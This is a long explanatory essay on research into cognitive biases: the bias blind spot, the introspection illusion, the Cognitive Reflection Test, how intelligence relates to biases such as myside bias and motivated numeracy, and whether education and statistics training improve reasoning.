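In a final study, 297 people read either an unrelated article or a short text about a common error and how to avoid it. The error is attributing what people do to their character when their situation would explain it. Everyone then answered nine questions designed to produce this error. The training reduced errors among most people, but had no statistically significant effect on those with blind spots above 2.55 points. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may make people resist training.

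The figures also fit another interpretation. Among people who read the unrelated article, each extra point on the blind spot measure went with about 14% fewer errors. Among people who had the training, blind spot size was unrelated to errors. So after training, people with large blind spots did as well as others. They improved less because they had made fewer errors to begin with, and they may have been partly right to think they were less prone to this particular error.

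### The introspection illusion

Pronin argues that people use different evidence when they judge themselves and when they judge others. Suppose Anna wonders whether Tom's charm influenced her. She searches her memory of the interviews for a wish to favour him, or a moment when she let his manner outweigh his CV, and finds neither. But if his charm worked by making his answers sound better, she would have had no such thought to remember. She would find nothing whether or not she was biased, so she learns very little from the search, but she mistakenly treats it as evidence that she was fair.

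Someone judging a colleague can't search his thoughts, so she relies on what he did and what she believes about people in general. If he has hired three men in a row who share his sense of humour, she concludes that he is biased, even if he assures her that he thought only about their qualifications. Pronin uses the term "introspection illusion" for people's tendency to trust their own introspection as evidence about what influenced them, but distrust other people's.

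People know more about their own thoughts than about anyone else's, but this doesn't fully explain why they see bias in others and not in themselves, because they discount other people's thoughts even when they can hear them. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people considered their thoughts more than their behaviour when judging their own bias, but did not do this when judging others. They also recorded people saying whatever came to mind as they considered whether they had been biased, and played the recordings to others. The speakers persuaded themselves that they had probably not been biased, but the listeners were not persuaded.

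The same researchers had some students read about how much people do without being aware of it. These students no longer rated themselves as less biased than others. This is the best evidence for Pronin's explanation, because the researchers changed what people believed about introspection and the blind spot disappeared. But the students may just have learned that it sounds naive to claim to be unbiased. Pronin also says it is unknown whether such lessons lead people to correct their judgements. Anna, for example, could accept that she is as biased as any other manager and still choose Tom.

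Disagreement can also produce a blind spot, because people tend to assume that they see things as they are, a belief that psychologists call naive realism. When someone who knows the same facts reaches a different conclusion, people infer that something must have distorted that person's view, and they can do so without examining their own thinking. For example, American students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw self-interest as a stronger influence on the president than students who supported it did.

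### Three explanations compared

*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested three explanations in two experiments with 1,057 Americans and Canadians. The first experiment used the questionnaire from Scopelliti and colleagues, but asked about "the average survey respondent" instead of the average American. Participants rated others' bias at 4.73 and their own at 4.20. The gap of 0.53 was about a third of what Scopelliti and colleagues found, perhaps because people think better of a group they belong to. The second experiment covered six biases, including the error in the Linda problem, and participants did unrelated tasks between rating themselves and rating others. The gap was 0.48, and it appeared for all six biases.

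The first explanation is that people with large blind spots really are less biased. In both experiments, people who did better on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20), much as Richard West and colleagues had found in 2012. In the first experiment this was because the better reasoners rated themselves as less biased, and in the second because they rated other people as more biased. The second experiment also tested people for the six biases, and a larger blind spot went with less actual bias only for the halo effect, the tendency to judge attractive people too favourably in other respects.

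Mandel and colleagues therefore reject this explanation, but their test was rough. They measured each bias by giving two groups different versions of a question and comparing the answers, so an individual's answer was not a good measure of their own bias. They could easily have missed a weak relation.

For the second explanation, Pronin's introspection illusion, they asked 404 people how they had made their ratings. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

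| How people said they judged | Rating themselves | Rating others |
|---|---|---|
| By trying to get inside the person's head | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| By considering how people generally behave | 4.67 | 4.80 |

Pronin and Kugler had found that people relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. In this study, people said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. People who showed more of the pattern Pronin predicts had slightly larger blind spots, but the correlation was only 0.11, so it explained about 1% of the variation. The correlation was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took account of reasoning ability and open-mindedness.

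This finding weakens Pronin's explanation, but it depends on people's reports of how they reached a judgement, which are often wrong. The second question was also about people in general, not the participant's own behaviour. Anna could think hard about how managers usually behave without considering whom she has hired.

The third explanation is that the blind spot comes largely from how researchers ask the question. They first tell participants that psychologists have found a certain bias in people. A participant who believes this will say that the average person shows it. But it doesn't follow that she shows it herself, so she has to judge that in some other way. Her ratings of herself and of the average person may therefore differ without any failure of self-knowledge.

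Mandel and colleagues predicted from this that more people would rate others above the middle of the scale than would rate themselves above it, and that ratings of others would vary less than self-ratings. Both predictions were correct. In the first experiment, 74% rated others above the middle and 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. The researchers conclude that this explanation has the most support, and that if it is the main explanation, the blind spot may matter little outside the laboratory.

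However, both results would also be likely if the blind spot were real. People who think others are more biased than they are themselves will put others above the middle of the scale more often. Self-ratings should vary more in any case, because each participant rates a different person when rating themselves, but they all rate the same average respondent. A better test would vary what people read about the bias before they give their ratings, but Mandel and colleagues did not do this.

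Pronin's earlier studies provide some evidence for both sides. In the first survey, students also rated one of their parents, and they considered the parent about as unbiased as themselves. Mandel and colleagues think this supports their view, because a general statement about people gives students little information about a parent they know well. Pronin and her colleagues think the students were reluctant to call a parent more biased than themselves.

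But the second survey introduced the habit of underestimating how long tasks take in the same way as the other biases, and students did not rate their classmates as more prone to it than themselves. They should have if they were merely repeating what they had read about people in general. The wording also can't easily explain why high scorers on the bogus test saw more bias in their partners than in themselves, because each was judging one person whose opinion they had in front of them. The wording of the question probably makes the blind spot look larger than it is, but is unlikely to be the whole cause.

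### How a good reason hides a bias

In Pronin's account, people who look for bias in their own thoughts don't find any. Anna also finds a reason for her decision, Tom's experience of audits. Since this seems to explain the whole decision, nothing prompts her to look further. A rationalisation can therefore feel like positive evidence that she was fair. The more sensible the reason is, the stronger this evidence will seem, even if the reason had no effect on the choice.

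In a study of electric shocks that Nisbett and Wilson cite, some people took a pill that they believed would cause the same unpleasant symptoms as the shocks. According to *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they tolerated shocks four times as strong as other participants did. Only three of the 12 connected this with the pill. Others gave other reasons, such as having got used to electricity by playing with radios as a child. When the researchers explained their theory, most said that it was interesting and probably true of the other participants, but not of themselves.

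These people both invented a reason and had a blind spot, but their answers don't show that one caused the other. Nisbett and Wilson took the answers from unpublished data, and the original 1966 article does not report them. As with the shoppers in the stocking study, some of the 12 may have been right to deny the influence.

Pronin's review cites somewhat closer evidence. People are more likely to correct for a bias when their thoughts suggest that they are biased, and more likely to deny it when their thoughts seem unbiased. A good reason presumably seems unbiased. In the hiring study that Tierney and Uhlmann describe, people who rationalised their decisions discriminated more by sex and thought themselves more objective. But people who already think they are objective may be more willing to trust whatever reason comes to mind, so their sense of objectivity could have led them to rationalise.

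These studies did not vary whether people had a good reason for their judgement and then measure their blind spots. Researchers could do this by showing managers filmed interviews with a charming candidate and a dull one. Half of the managers would see CVs that gave the charming candidate slightly more audit experience, and the other half would see two equally good CVs. The analysis would have to allow for managers whose choice really did depend on the extra experience. If reasons contribute to the blind spot, managers who chose the charming candidate should be surer that his charm had not influenced them when they could point to his experience, but no less ready to suspect that charm had influenced other managers.

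## Does intelligence protect against bias?

If a good reason can hide a bias, people who are good at finding reasons may be no less prone to bias than anyone else. Intelligent people might make fewer biased judgements but be no better at noticing the ones they make. They might also be unusually good at defending them. Psychologists have studied each possibility, with different results.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

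The bat-and-ball problem is the first question in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick designed to measure how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. The other two questions are these:

- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets?
- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a whole lake after 48 days. How long did it take to cover half the lake?

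The correct answers are five minutes and 47 days, though 100 minutes and 24 days are tempting. Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in the same time. The patch doubles in size every day, so it covered half the lake on day 47, one day before it covered the whole lake.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities.

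| Where people took the test | Average score out of 3 | Solved none | Solved all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton University | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
| Harvard University | 1.43 | 20% | 20% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
| Michigan State University | 0.79 | 49% | 6% |
| University of Toledo | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |
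| Everyone, including other places | 1.24 | 33% | 17% |

Even at MIT, fewer than half of the students solved all three problems. The Harvard figures come from only 51 members of a student choir, 42 of them women, and women scored lower than men on average (1.03 versus 1.47). But the table clearly supports the weaker claim that some intelligent people still make mistakes.

Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) had a correlation of 0.44 with scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and 0.43 with scores on a 12-minute intelligence test that employers use. These correlations also count against the strong version of the claim, that intelligent people go wrong as often as anybody else.

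People with high CRT scores were also more consistent about risk. Among people who solved none of the three problems, 19% preferred a 75% chance of winning $200 to a certain $100. When the same sums were losses, 54% preferred the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky had described this switch from caution to risk in 1979. The switch disappeared among people who solved all three problems, of whom 38% preferred the gamble for gains and 31% preferred it for losses.

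Psychologists disagree about why people who score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) tend to make better decisions. Solving its problems takes both some arithmetic and a willingness to doubt the first answer. Sinayev and Peters (2015) tried to separate the two in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*. They concluded that numerical ability explained the link between CRT scores and decisions, and that resisting the tempting answer added nothing.

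*Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024) concludes the opposite. The researchers gave people eight problems of this kind, told them which answers were wrong, and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9. The new scores predicted mathematical ability better than the old ones did, but predicted people's beliefs and preferences less well. If the test predicted those beliefs and preferences only because it measured arithmetic, the new scores should have predicted them better, since they were a purer measure of arithmetic. The test therefore seems to measure, at least in part, whether people notice mistakes they could correct.

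### What a correlation of 0.3 means for two people

In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) report that intelligence usually correlates at about 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on problems about probability and scientific reasoning. They conclude that intelligence is "no inoculation" against many kinds of irrational thinking.

To see what a correlation of 0.3 means, suppose that Ruth has an IQ of 115 and Sam has an IQ of 85. The average IQ is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. Ruth is therefore one standard deviation above average and Sam is one below. They both take a reasoning test with an average score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The best prediction of each score is:

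predicted score = 10 + 0.3 × (standard deviations above average IQ) × 3

This gives 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 for Ruth and 10 − 0.9 = 9.1 for Sam. But a correlation of 0.3 means that IQ accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores (0.3² = 0.09), so many people will score well above or below their predicted score. If scores follow the usual bell curve, someone with Ruth's IQ will outscore someone with Sam's IQ of 85 about 67% of the time.

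Most pairs of people are closer in intelligence than Ruth and Sam. If we pick two people at random, the more intelligent one will do better about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Intelligence makes a clear difference across thousands of people, but Anna's colleagues could learn little from her IQ about whether she had judged Tom fairly.

### Why ability helps with some biases and not others

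The correlation varies between biases. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found in seven studies that many well-known biases were unrelated to ability. In a further experiment, more able people tended to avoid some other biases. The table gives examples of both kinds.

| Bias | What people do | Weaker in more able people? |
|---|---|---|
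| Framing effect | Prefer meat that is "75% lean" to meat that is "25% fat" | No |
| Anchoring | Let an irrelevant number influence an estimate | No |
| Outcome bias | Judge a decision by how it happened to turn out | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Continue with something because they have already paid for it | No |
| Belief bias | Accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Matching bias | Pick the cards that the rule mentions in Wason's puzzle | Yes |
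| Denominator neglect | Prefer a 9 in 100 chance to a 1 in 10 chance | Yes |
| Probability matching | Guess "red" 70% of the time because red comes up 70% of the time | Yes |

Probability matching is an error because it produces fewer correct guesses than always choosing the more common outcome. If 70% of outcomes are red and the rest are black, someone who guesses "red" 70% of the time and "black" 30% of the time will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), compared with 70% for someone who always guesses "red".

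Stanovich and West explain the difference between the two groups of biases by what a person needs in order to correct an error. She has to know the relevant rule, notice that her first answer breaks it, and then hold that answer back while she works out a better one. Intelligence helps most with the last step, which relies on working memory. We can write this as a product:

chance of correcting the error = chance of knowing the rule × chance of noticing the problem × chance of completing the correction

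Suppose 80% of both able and less able people know the rule. Of those who know it and notice the problem, 90% of able people and 50% of less able people correct their answer. If the question makes the problem obvious to everyone, 72% of able people (0.8 × 1 × 0.9) and 40% of less able people (0.8 × 1 × 0.5) will answer correctly. If only 10% of each group notices the problem, the figures fall to 7.2% and 4%, even though able people who notice it are as good at correcting their answer as before.

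Whether people notice a bias may depend on the experiment's design. In a within-subjects design, each person sees both versions of a question, so someone judging both statements about Linda may see that one includes the other. In a between-subjects design, each group judges a different statement, so nobody has the comparison that might remind them of the rule. Stanovich and West found that many classic biases were largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs.

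Kahneman has said that much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment, in which each participant sees only one version of a case. Anna met a charming Tom but not an equally qualified dull one, so she never had to explain why she would treat them differently.

Between-subjects designs make it hard to detect a link between bias and ability. If each person judges only one statement about Linda, nobody has an individual bias score. Researchers have to test whether the gap between the two groups differs between more and less able people, which takes many more participants than an ordinary correlation. Most of the participants were also university students, who differ less in ability than people in general. If the correlation in the whole population were 0.3, it would be only about 0.19 among students whose ability scores were 60% as spread out. Some biases that seemed unrelated to ability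 may therefore be weakly related to it.

### Mindware

People can't apply a rule they have never learned. Stanovich calls such rules and knowledge "mindware", a word he took from the psychologist David Perkins. Stanovich and West give the example of a virus that one person in 1,000 has. A test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have the virus. If a person chosen at random tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

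The most common answer is 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%. Of 1,000 people, one has the virus and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive (0.05 × 999), so only one of about 51 positive results is correct. This calculation is easy to follow, but a very intelligent person who has never learned to consider how rare a disease is may not think of doing it.

Some of what people learn makes their thinking worse. Stanovich calls this contaminated mindware, and astrology is one example. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of his ideas on a discussion forum, mentions Albania, where half of adults fell victim to Ponzi schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money. The introspection illusion rests on the belief that people can detect their own biases by looking inward, a belief the summary also classes as partly contaminated mindware.

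The division into knowing, noticing and correcting is useful, but psychologists can misuse it to explain any result after the fact. They can say the problem was easy to notice if ability reduces a bias, and hard to notice if it doesn't. The theory does make one clear prediction, which is that the same bias should depend on ability when people see both options but not when they see only one.

### A stronger link with intelligence

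Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for half of that prediction in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*. They gave seven problems like the one about Linda to 331 people in Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college, and showed both statements side by side. People who did better on a test of reasoning with patterns also did better on these problems, with a correlation of 0.39.

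The participants also solved Wason's card problems and problems like the one about the boxers. The researchers used a statistical method that estimates only what several tests have in common. Measured this way, intelligence and rational thinking correlated at 0.54, much higher than most correlations between individual tests.

This method gives higher figures mainly because short tests are unreliable. A person who gets three problems right today might get only one right next week, and such random variation hides part of any relationship. As a rough guide:

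observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure chance to 1 for a perfectly consistent test. It was 0.46 for problems like the one about the boxers and 0.81 for the reasoning test. With these reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.54 should appear as 0.54 × √(0.46 × 0.81) = 0.33, which is what Burgoyne and colleagues observed. The card problems had a reliability of 0.66, so the same true correlation should appear as 0.39, but the observed correlation was only 0.19. Unreliable measurement therefore can't explain why success on the card problems was so weakly related to ability. The problems may have been too hard to separate people by ability, since people solved an average of 0.74 out of 10.

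The researchers also gave people problems like the one about the virus, but on these the more able people gave worse answers, as Stanovich and West had found in 1998. The scoring, which measured how far each answer was from the correct percentage, may be partly responsible. In one problem, 1% of people have skin cancer and a test is 99.5% accurate, so someone who tests positive has a 67% chance of having cancer. Someone who understands the test but ignores how rare the disease is will answer 99.5%, which is 32.5 points too high, while someone who has no idea and guesses 50% will be only 17 points out. Burgoyne and colleagues left this task out of their main analysis because it would have made the combined score hard to interpret, but this also left out evidence against a single ability to think rationally.

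The researchers also measured how well people could control their attention. In one task, people had to look away from a flashing asterisk, although the natural response is to look at it. Attention control correlated with rational thinking at 0.49 and accounted for part of the link between reasoning ability and rational thinking. We would expect this if people with higher reasoning ability are better at holding back a tempting answer, but a correlation can't show that they avoided errors this way.

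A correlation of 0.54 means that intelligence and rational thinking share 29% of their variation. If we could measure both traits perfectly in two people picked at random, the more intelligent person would also be the more rational one about 68% of the time. In 2016, Stanovich and his colleagues had found a stronger link with their own, much broader test of rational thinking, which has 20 parts. Burgoyne and colleagues report that its correlation with a short ability test was about 0.70. Some of that link may exist because the test covers knowledge of subjects such as probability, which able people may learn more easily.

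The claim that intelligence gives no protection against bias is too strong. More intelligent people do better on most tests of reasoning, and the older studies of students underestimated their advantage. The best evidence for the claim concerns biases that nothing in the situation prompts people to notice.

### Do able people correct more errors, or make fewer?

In the usual account of fast and slow thinking, everyone has the same tempting intuitions, and people with higher cognitive ability are better at overriding them. If so, ability should mainly predict how often people change a wrong first answer to a right one. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) tested this in *The smart intuitor* with the two-response method. People gave a first answer under a time limit while doing a memory task, then answered again with time to think.

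Cognitive ability correlated more strongly with correct first answers (0.44) than with corrections of wrong first answers (0.22). Raoelison and colleagues conclude that more able people have more accurate intuitions.

An earlier study, *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions* (Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues, 2018), also found signs of this using a different method. Thompson and colleagues modelled their task on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. The word's meaning slows people down because they can't help reading it. In the study, people were given problems in which logic or statistics conflicted with belief, and were told which to follow. More able people had trouble ignoring the numbers when told to follow belief, while less able people had more trouble ignoring their beliefs when told to follow the numbers. The statistical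 answer seemed to come automatically to the more able group.

But the two-response method may not stop able people from thinking slowly. The memory task is meant to occupy working memory, and people with a larger working memory will have more left over. They may also need less time to think, so their quick correct answers could come from a few seconds of deliberate reasoning. A strict deadline did not change the pattern in the study by Thompson and colleagues, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

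If able people do have better intuitions, they may have acquired them through practice. Someone who has solved hundreds of problems about proportions may come to see at once that 995 technicians outweigh five boxers. *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study that supports this idea, in which the link between ability and correct intuitions took time to develop and teenagers relied heavily on slow thinking to solve logical puzzles until it did. On this view, slow thinking still matters for good judgement, but people do much of it years beforehand.

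### Do able people notice their own biases?

Mata and colleagues found that people who do well on the CRT are better at judging how hard it is. In Frederick's studies, those who said the ball costs 10 cents estimated that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who said 5 cents estimated 62%. *Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a 2021 study, found that people who gave more of the tempting answers were more overconfident about their own scores.

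This insight is limited because it depends on having found the right answer. A person can be good at this and still not know how easily anchoring or a charming manner influences her, because these biases don't produce a calculation error that she could find.

Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested this wider kind of insight in 2012. They measured the blind spots of students at James Madison University in Virginia. The students also took the CRT, reported their SAT scores, and filled in questionnaires about how much they enjoyed thinking and how open-minded they were.

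In the first study, of 482 students, the more able students had slightly larger blind spots, although they should have had smaller ones if intelligence helped people to see their own biases. The blind spot correlated positively with all four measures, from about 0.10 to 0.26. In a second, smaller study, its correlation with CRT scores was again about 0.10 but was not statistically significant. Mandel and colleagues later found a similarly weak link.

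The cautiously titled paper "Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot" said that most biases weaken as ability increases, or are unrelated to it, and that the blind spot was unusual because it did not weaken. The journalist Jonah Lehrer wrote about the paper in the *New Yorker* under the headline "Why Smart People Are Stupid", and gave nearly the opposite impression, that clever people are more biased.

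Even the finding about the blind spot is hard to interpret. If ability reduces most biases, more able students will more often be right when they say they are less biased than average. West and colleagues tried to rule this out by choosing biases that earlier research had found to be unrelated to ability and testing the students for them. They found very little relation between ability and these biases, but more able students showed slightly less outcome bias, less myside bias and less anchoring on one of two questions. The researchers had only one or two questions for each bias, so they could easily have missed other small differences.

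West and colleagues suggest that able students expect to avoid bias better than others because they usually do better at mental tasks. That is a sensible guess for someone with no other information, but it is wrong for these biases. Researchers could test this explanation by telling students that clever people are as prone to a bias as anyone else and seeing whether the correlation disappears.

The correlations are small. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in blind spots, and one of 0.26 for about 7%. These results count against the idea that intelligence helps people recognise when they are likely to be biased, but they don't show that clever people have much larger blind spots than others.

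### Judging evidence for one's own side

Myside bias means judging or producing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on it in 2013 and concluded that the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

In one experiment, American students read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash, and 78.4% of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same figures about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The figures were real data for the Explorer. Students whose ability was above the group's average showed this bias as much as the others.

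National loyalty may not explain all of the gap of 27 percentage points. Some students may also have felt more entitled to say what their own country should do than what Germany should do. Since each student read only one version, none had to reconcile the two opinions.

The researchers found much the same with beliefs that people bring from their own lives. Smokers were less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who drank more were less likely to accept the health risks of alcohol. Stanovich and West found myside bias on 15 such issues, and the bias was no smaller among the more able students on any of them.

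Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments. They found that people with better verbal ability did this more skilfully, whether or not they liked the conclusions. But people at all levels of verbal ability were harsher about experiments whose conclusions they disliked, and by about the same amount.

These results seem to contradict the finding that more intelligent people are less prone to belief bias, which also involves favouring what one believes. Stanovich and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions. In tests of belief bias, researchers tell people to assume that statements such as "all things that are smoked are good for the health" are true, and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. In tests of myside bias, they don't tell people to set their opinions aside. More intelligent people seem to be better at ignoring their beliefs when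 told to, but no more likely to think of doing so themselves.

### Motivated numeracy

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic made the stronger claim in 2017 that people who are good with numbers use this skill selectively to protect their political group's views, and so become more biased than people without it. They called this motivated numeracy.

Researchers asked 1,111 Americans to interpret a table of results. Some saw results from an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

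| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better, or 75%, compared with 107 of the 128 who did not, or 84%. The cream appears to work because 223 is the largest number in the table, but many more patients used the cream than did not, so we have to compare proportions. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so for them the correct answer was that the cream helped.

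The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control.

| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned carrying concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not ban it | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without one, so in this version the ban seems to have done harm. When the researchers swapped the headings, crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and in 84% of those without, so the ban seems to have helped.

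Most people got the skin-cream problem wrong, though people with stronger numerical skills did better. In the gun-control problem, people were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics. This advantage was about 25 percentage points among people with weaker numerical skills and about 45 among those with stronger skills.

Kahan and colleagues explain this as follows. In one version of the table, the percentages suggest that the ban did harm, but the tempting answer is that it reduced crime. A numerate Democrat accepts that answer because she would like it to be true. A numerate Republican dislikes it, so he looks for a mistake and works out the percentages. In the other version, the Republican accepts the tempting answer and the Democrat checks it. People who can't work out the percentages get the problem wrong more often, whatever their politics, so they have less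 opportunity to be selective about which answers they check.

This explanation fits well with the idea that people use slow thinking to defend what they already believe. But it depends on the difference between 45 and 25 points, and the study measured that difference imprecisely because relatively few participants had strong numerical skills.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment, with their methods and analysis fixed in advance. They did not reproduce the main finding that political bias increases with numerical ability.

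Thérèse Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 Swedish adults a similar table about whether taking in refugees affects crime. People who identified mainly with their nation were 18 percentage points more likely than people with a more global outlook to answer correctly when the numbers linked refugees to more crime, and 20 points less likely when the numbers linked refugees to less crime. These biases were weaker among people with better numerical skills, the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues had found.

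In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported finding no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, nationally representative US sample. The original finding may therefore have been a chance result, or it may hold only under conditions nobody has yet identified.

Another objection applies even where researchers do find a difference. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that such experiments don't separate the effects of political loyalty from those of prior beliefs about the facts. A Democrat may check a table that shows a gun ban doing harm because she wants her party to be right, or because the result contradicts what she already believed about gun bans. Nobody has firm expectations about an imaginary skin cream, so comparing the gun-ban problem with the skin-cream problem can't show which explanation is right.

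Three studies measured people's existing beliefs about the facts and took them into account. Political identity still influenced how people judged evidence, but no more among able people than among others. The influence of existing beliefs, however, tended to increase with ability. In *Reasoning about climate change*, where people judged arguments about the climate before and after thinking them over, more time to think had a similar effect.

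Using one's beliefs as evidence is not necessarily a fault. An intelligent person may be better at seeing how a new claim fits with everything else she knows. But in the gun-control problem, the task is only to interpret the numbers, and a belief about gun control can't change the percentages. And if someone's beliefs are wrong, applying them more thoroughly will take her further from the truth.

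False news stories provide a test in which the facts are not in dispute. Pennycook and Rand reported in 2019 that people with higher CRT scores were better at telling false headlines from true ones, including headlines that flattered their own party. If able people mainly used their ability to defend their side, they should have been more willing to believe false headlines that flattered it. Ability, like the extra time in the later headline experiment, seems to help when people already know something that makes a story implausible.

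These studies measure which conclusions people reach. There is less evidence about how well people argue for them. Perkins found that people with higher IQs produced more arguments about an issue, but that IQ was much less related to the number of arguments they produced against their own position, so the extra arguments were mostly for their own side. Toplak and Stanovich later found no link between ability and the balance of arguments for and against, so it is unclear whether more able people's arguments are more one-sided or only more numerous.

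Intelligence could make a person's mistakes harder for others to find. If Anna were unusually intelligent, she might be no more likely to have chosen Tom over Priya for his charm, but she would probably give her colleagues more reasons for the choice. They would have to answer each one before they could persuade her that Priya was better.

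## Do education, expertise and training protect against bias?

Kahneman studied errors of judgement for more than forty years. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* he wrote that, apart from some effects of age, his intuitive judgements were as overconfident as when he started. He thought he had only become better at recognising situations in which errors are likely. If he was right about himself, learning about biases does little to change quick judgements, though other kinds of learning, such as a course in statistics or years of practice at one job, might do more.

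### General education

In *Learning to reason*, Perkins (2019) summarises his 1985 study of everyday argument. He asked people, ranging from first-year high school pupils to fourth-year graduate students, to think carefully about topical issues and write down everything that occurred to them. Each year of education added only about a tenth of a line of argument. At every level, people mostly gave reasons for their own side. Adults who had left education several years earlier did about as well as students with a similar amount of schooling.

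College students improve on standard tests of critical thinking. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) describes a study in which college students gained 0.44 standard deviations more over a year than people who were not at college. Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa found a much smaller gain, 0.18 standard deviations over two years, in their 2011 book *Academically Adrift*. In 2016 Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel combined the available studies and estimated a gain of 0.59 standard deviations over a whole degree. If scores follow a bell curve, that would put the average graduate above 72% of new students.

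These tests mostly ask people to assess arguments that someone else has written, about matters in which they have no stake. Perkins asked people to produce their own arguments, but even with that kind of task, the evidence is mixed. Toplak and Stanovich (2003), in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, asked 112 undergraduates for arguments on both sides of three issues, and students in later years showed less myside bias. The difference remained after they allowed for age and ability. However, they compared different students in each year, so the difference may have arisen because one-sided students were more likely to drop out.

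Disagreement can also be greater among more educated people. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff analysed American survey data on six scientific topics. People's beliefs about stem-cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution varied with their politics and religion, and their beliefs about climate change varied with their politics. On all four topics, the gap between the groups was wider among people with more education and more knowledge of science. They found little sign of such a gap on genetically modified food or nanotechnology.

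Educated people may use what they know to defend their group's position. They may also know better what that position is, or have read more of the sources their side trusts. A survey can't separate these explanations or show that education caused the gap. But it does give reason to doubt that more science teaching will by itself bring people's beliefs closer to the evidence.

### Learning statistics

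Plato believed that arithmetic made even slow students quicker at everything else, and European schools taught Latin and logic for similar reasons. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike found that practising one task, such as estimating the areas of small rectangles, did little to improve performance on slightly different tasks. Many psychologists concluded that general reasoning skills could not be taught.

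Richard Nisbett, who had argued with Timothy Wilson that people can't observe the causes of their judgements, was more hopeful about teaching people to judge well. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers: a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it comes from. In one of their problems, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day and wins on the right-hand one. An old man who has played both for years tells him that the right-hand machine is fixed so that players lose. A good answer is that Keith has far less evidence than the old man.

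The full training lasted about 25 minutes. People read about the law, watched the experimenter draw samples of coloured gumballs from an urn, and studied three worked examples. The 347 participants then answered questions about everyday situations.

| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Of these, share that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
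| Worked examples only | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and gumballs only | 56% | 67% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all answers that were good statistical ones. This share doubled, from 23% without training (0.42 × 0.54) to 45% with full training (0.64 × 0.71). The training helped as much on problems about choosing a college based on one visit as on problems about slot machines, although the worked examples covered only topics like sport and exam results.

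The participants knew that the training and the questions were connected, and the instructions told them that the law of large numbers might help. To avoid giving such hints, the researchers telephoned students on a statistics course at home, pretending to run a survey about sport. They asked, for example, why the best new baseball player of the year usually does worse in his second season. One good reason is that a player needs some luck to come first, and his luck is unlikely to be as good the next year. About 16% of students gave a statistical answer at the start of the course and 37% did at the end. In a later study, Fong and Nisbett found that a short training session still helped after two weeks, but by then it helped more with the topic people had practised on.

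Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested whether a longer education has similar effects. They gave University of Michigan graduate students a reasoning test when they arrived and another two years later. One question concerned a report that bald eagle sightings had risen by 35%. There might simply have been more people watching, so a careful reader would ask whether sightings of other birds had also risen. Psychology students improved greatly on such questions and medical students moderately, but law and chemistry students did not improve significantly.

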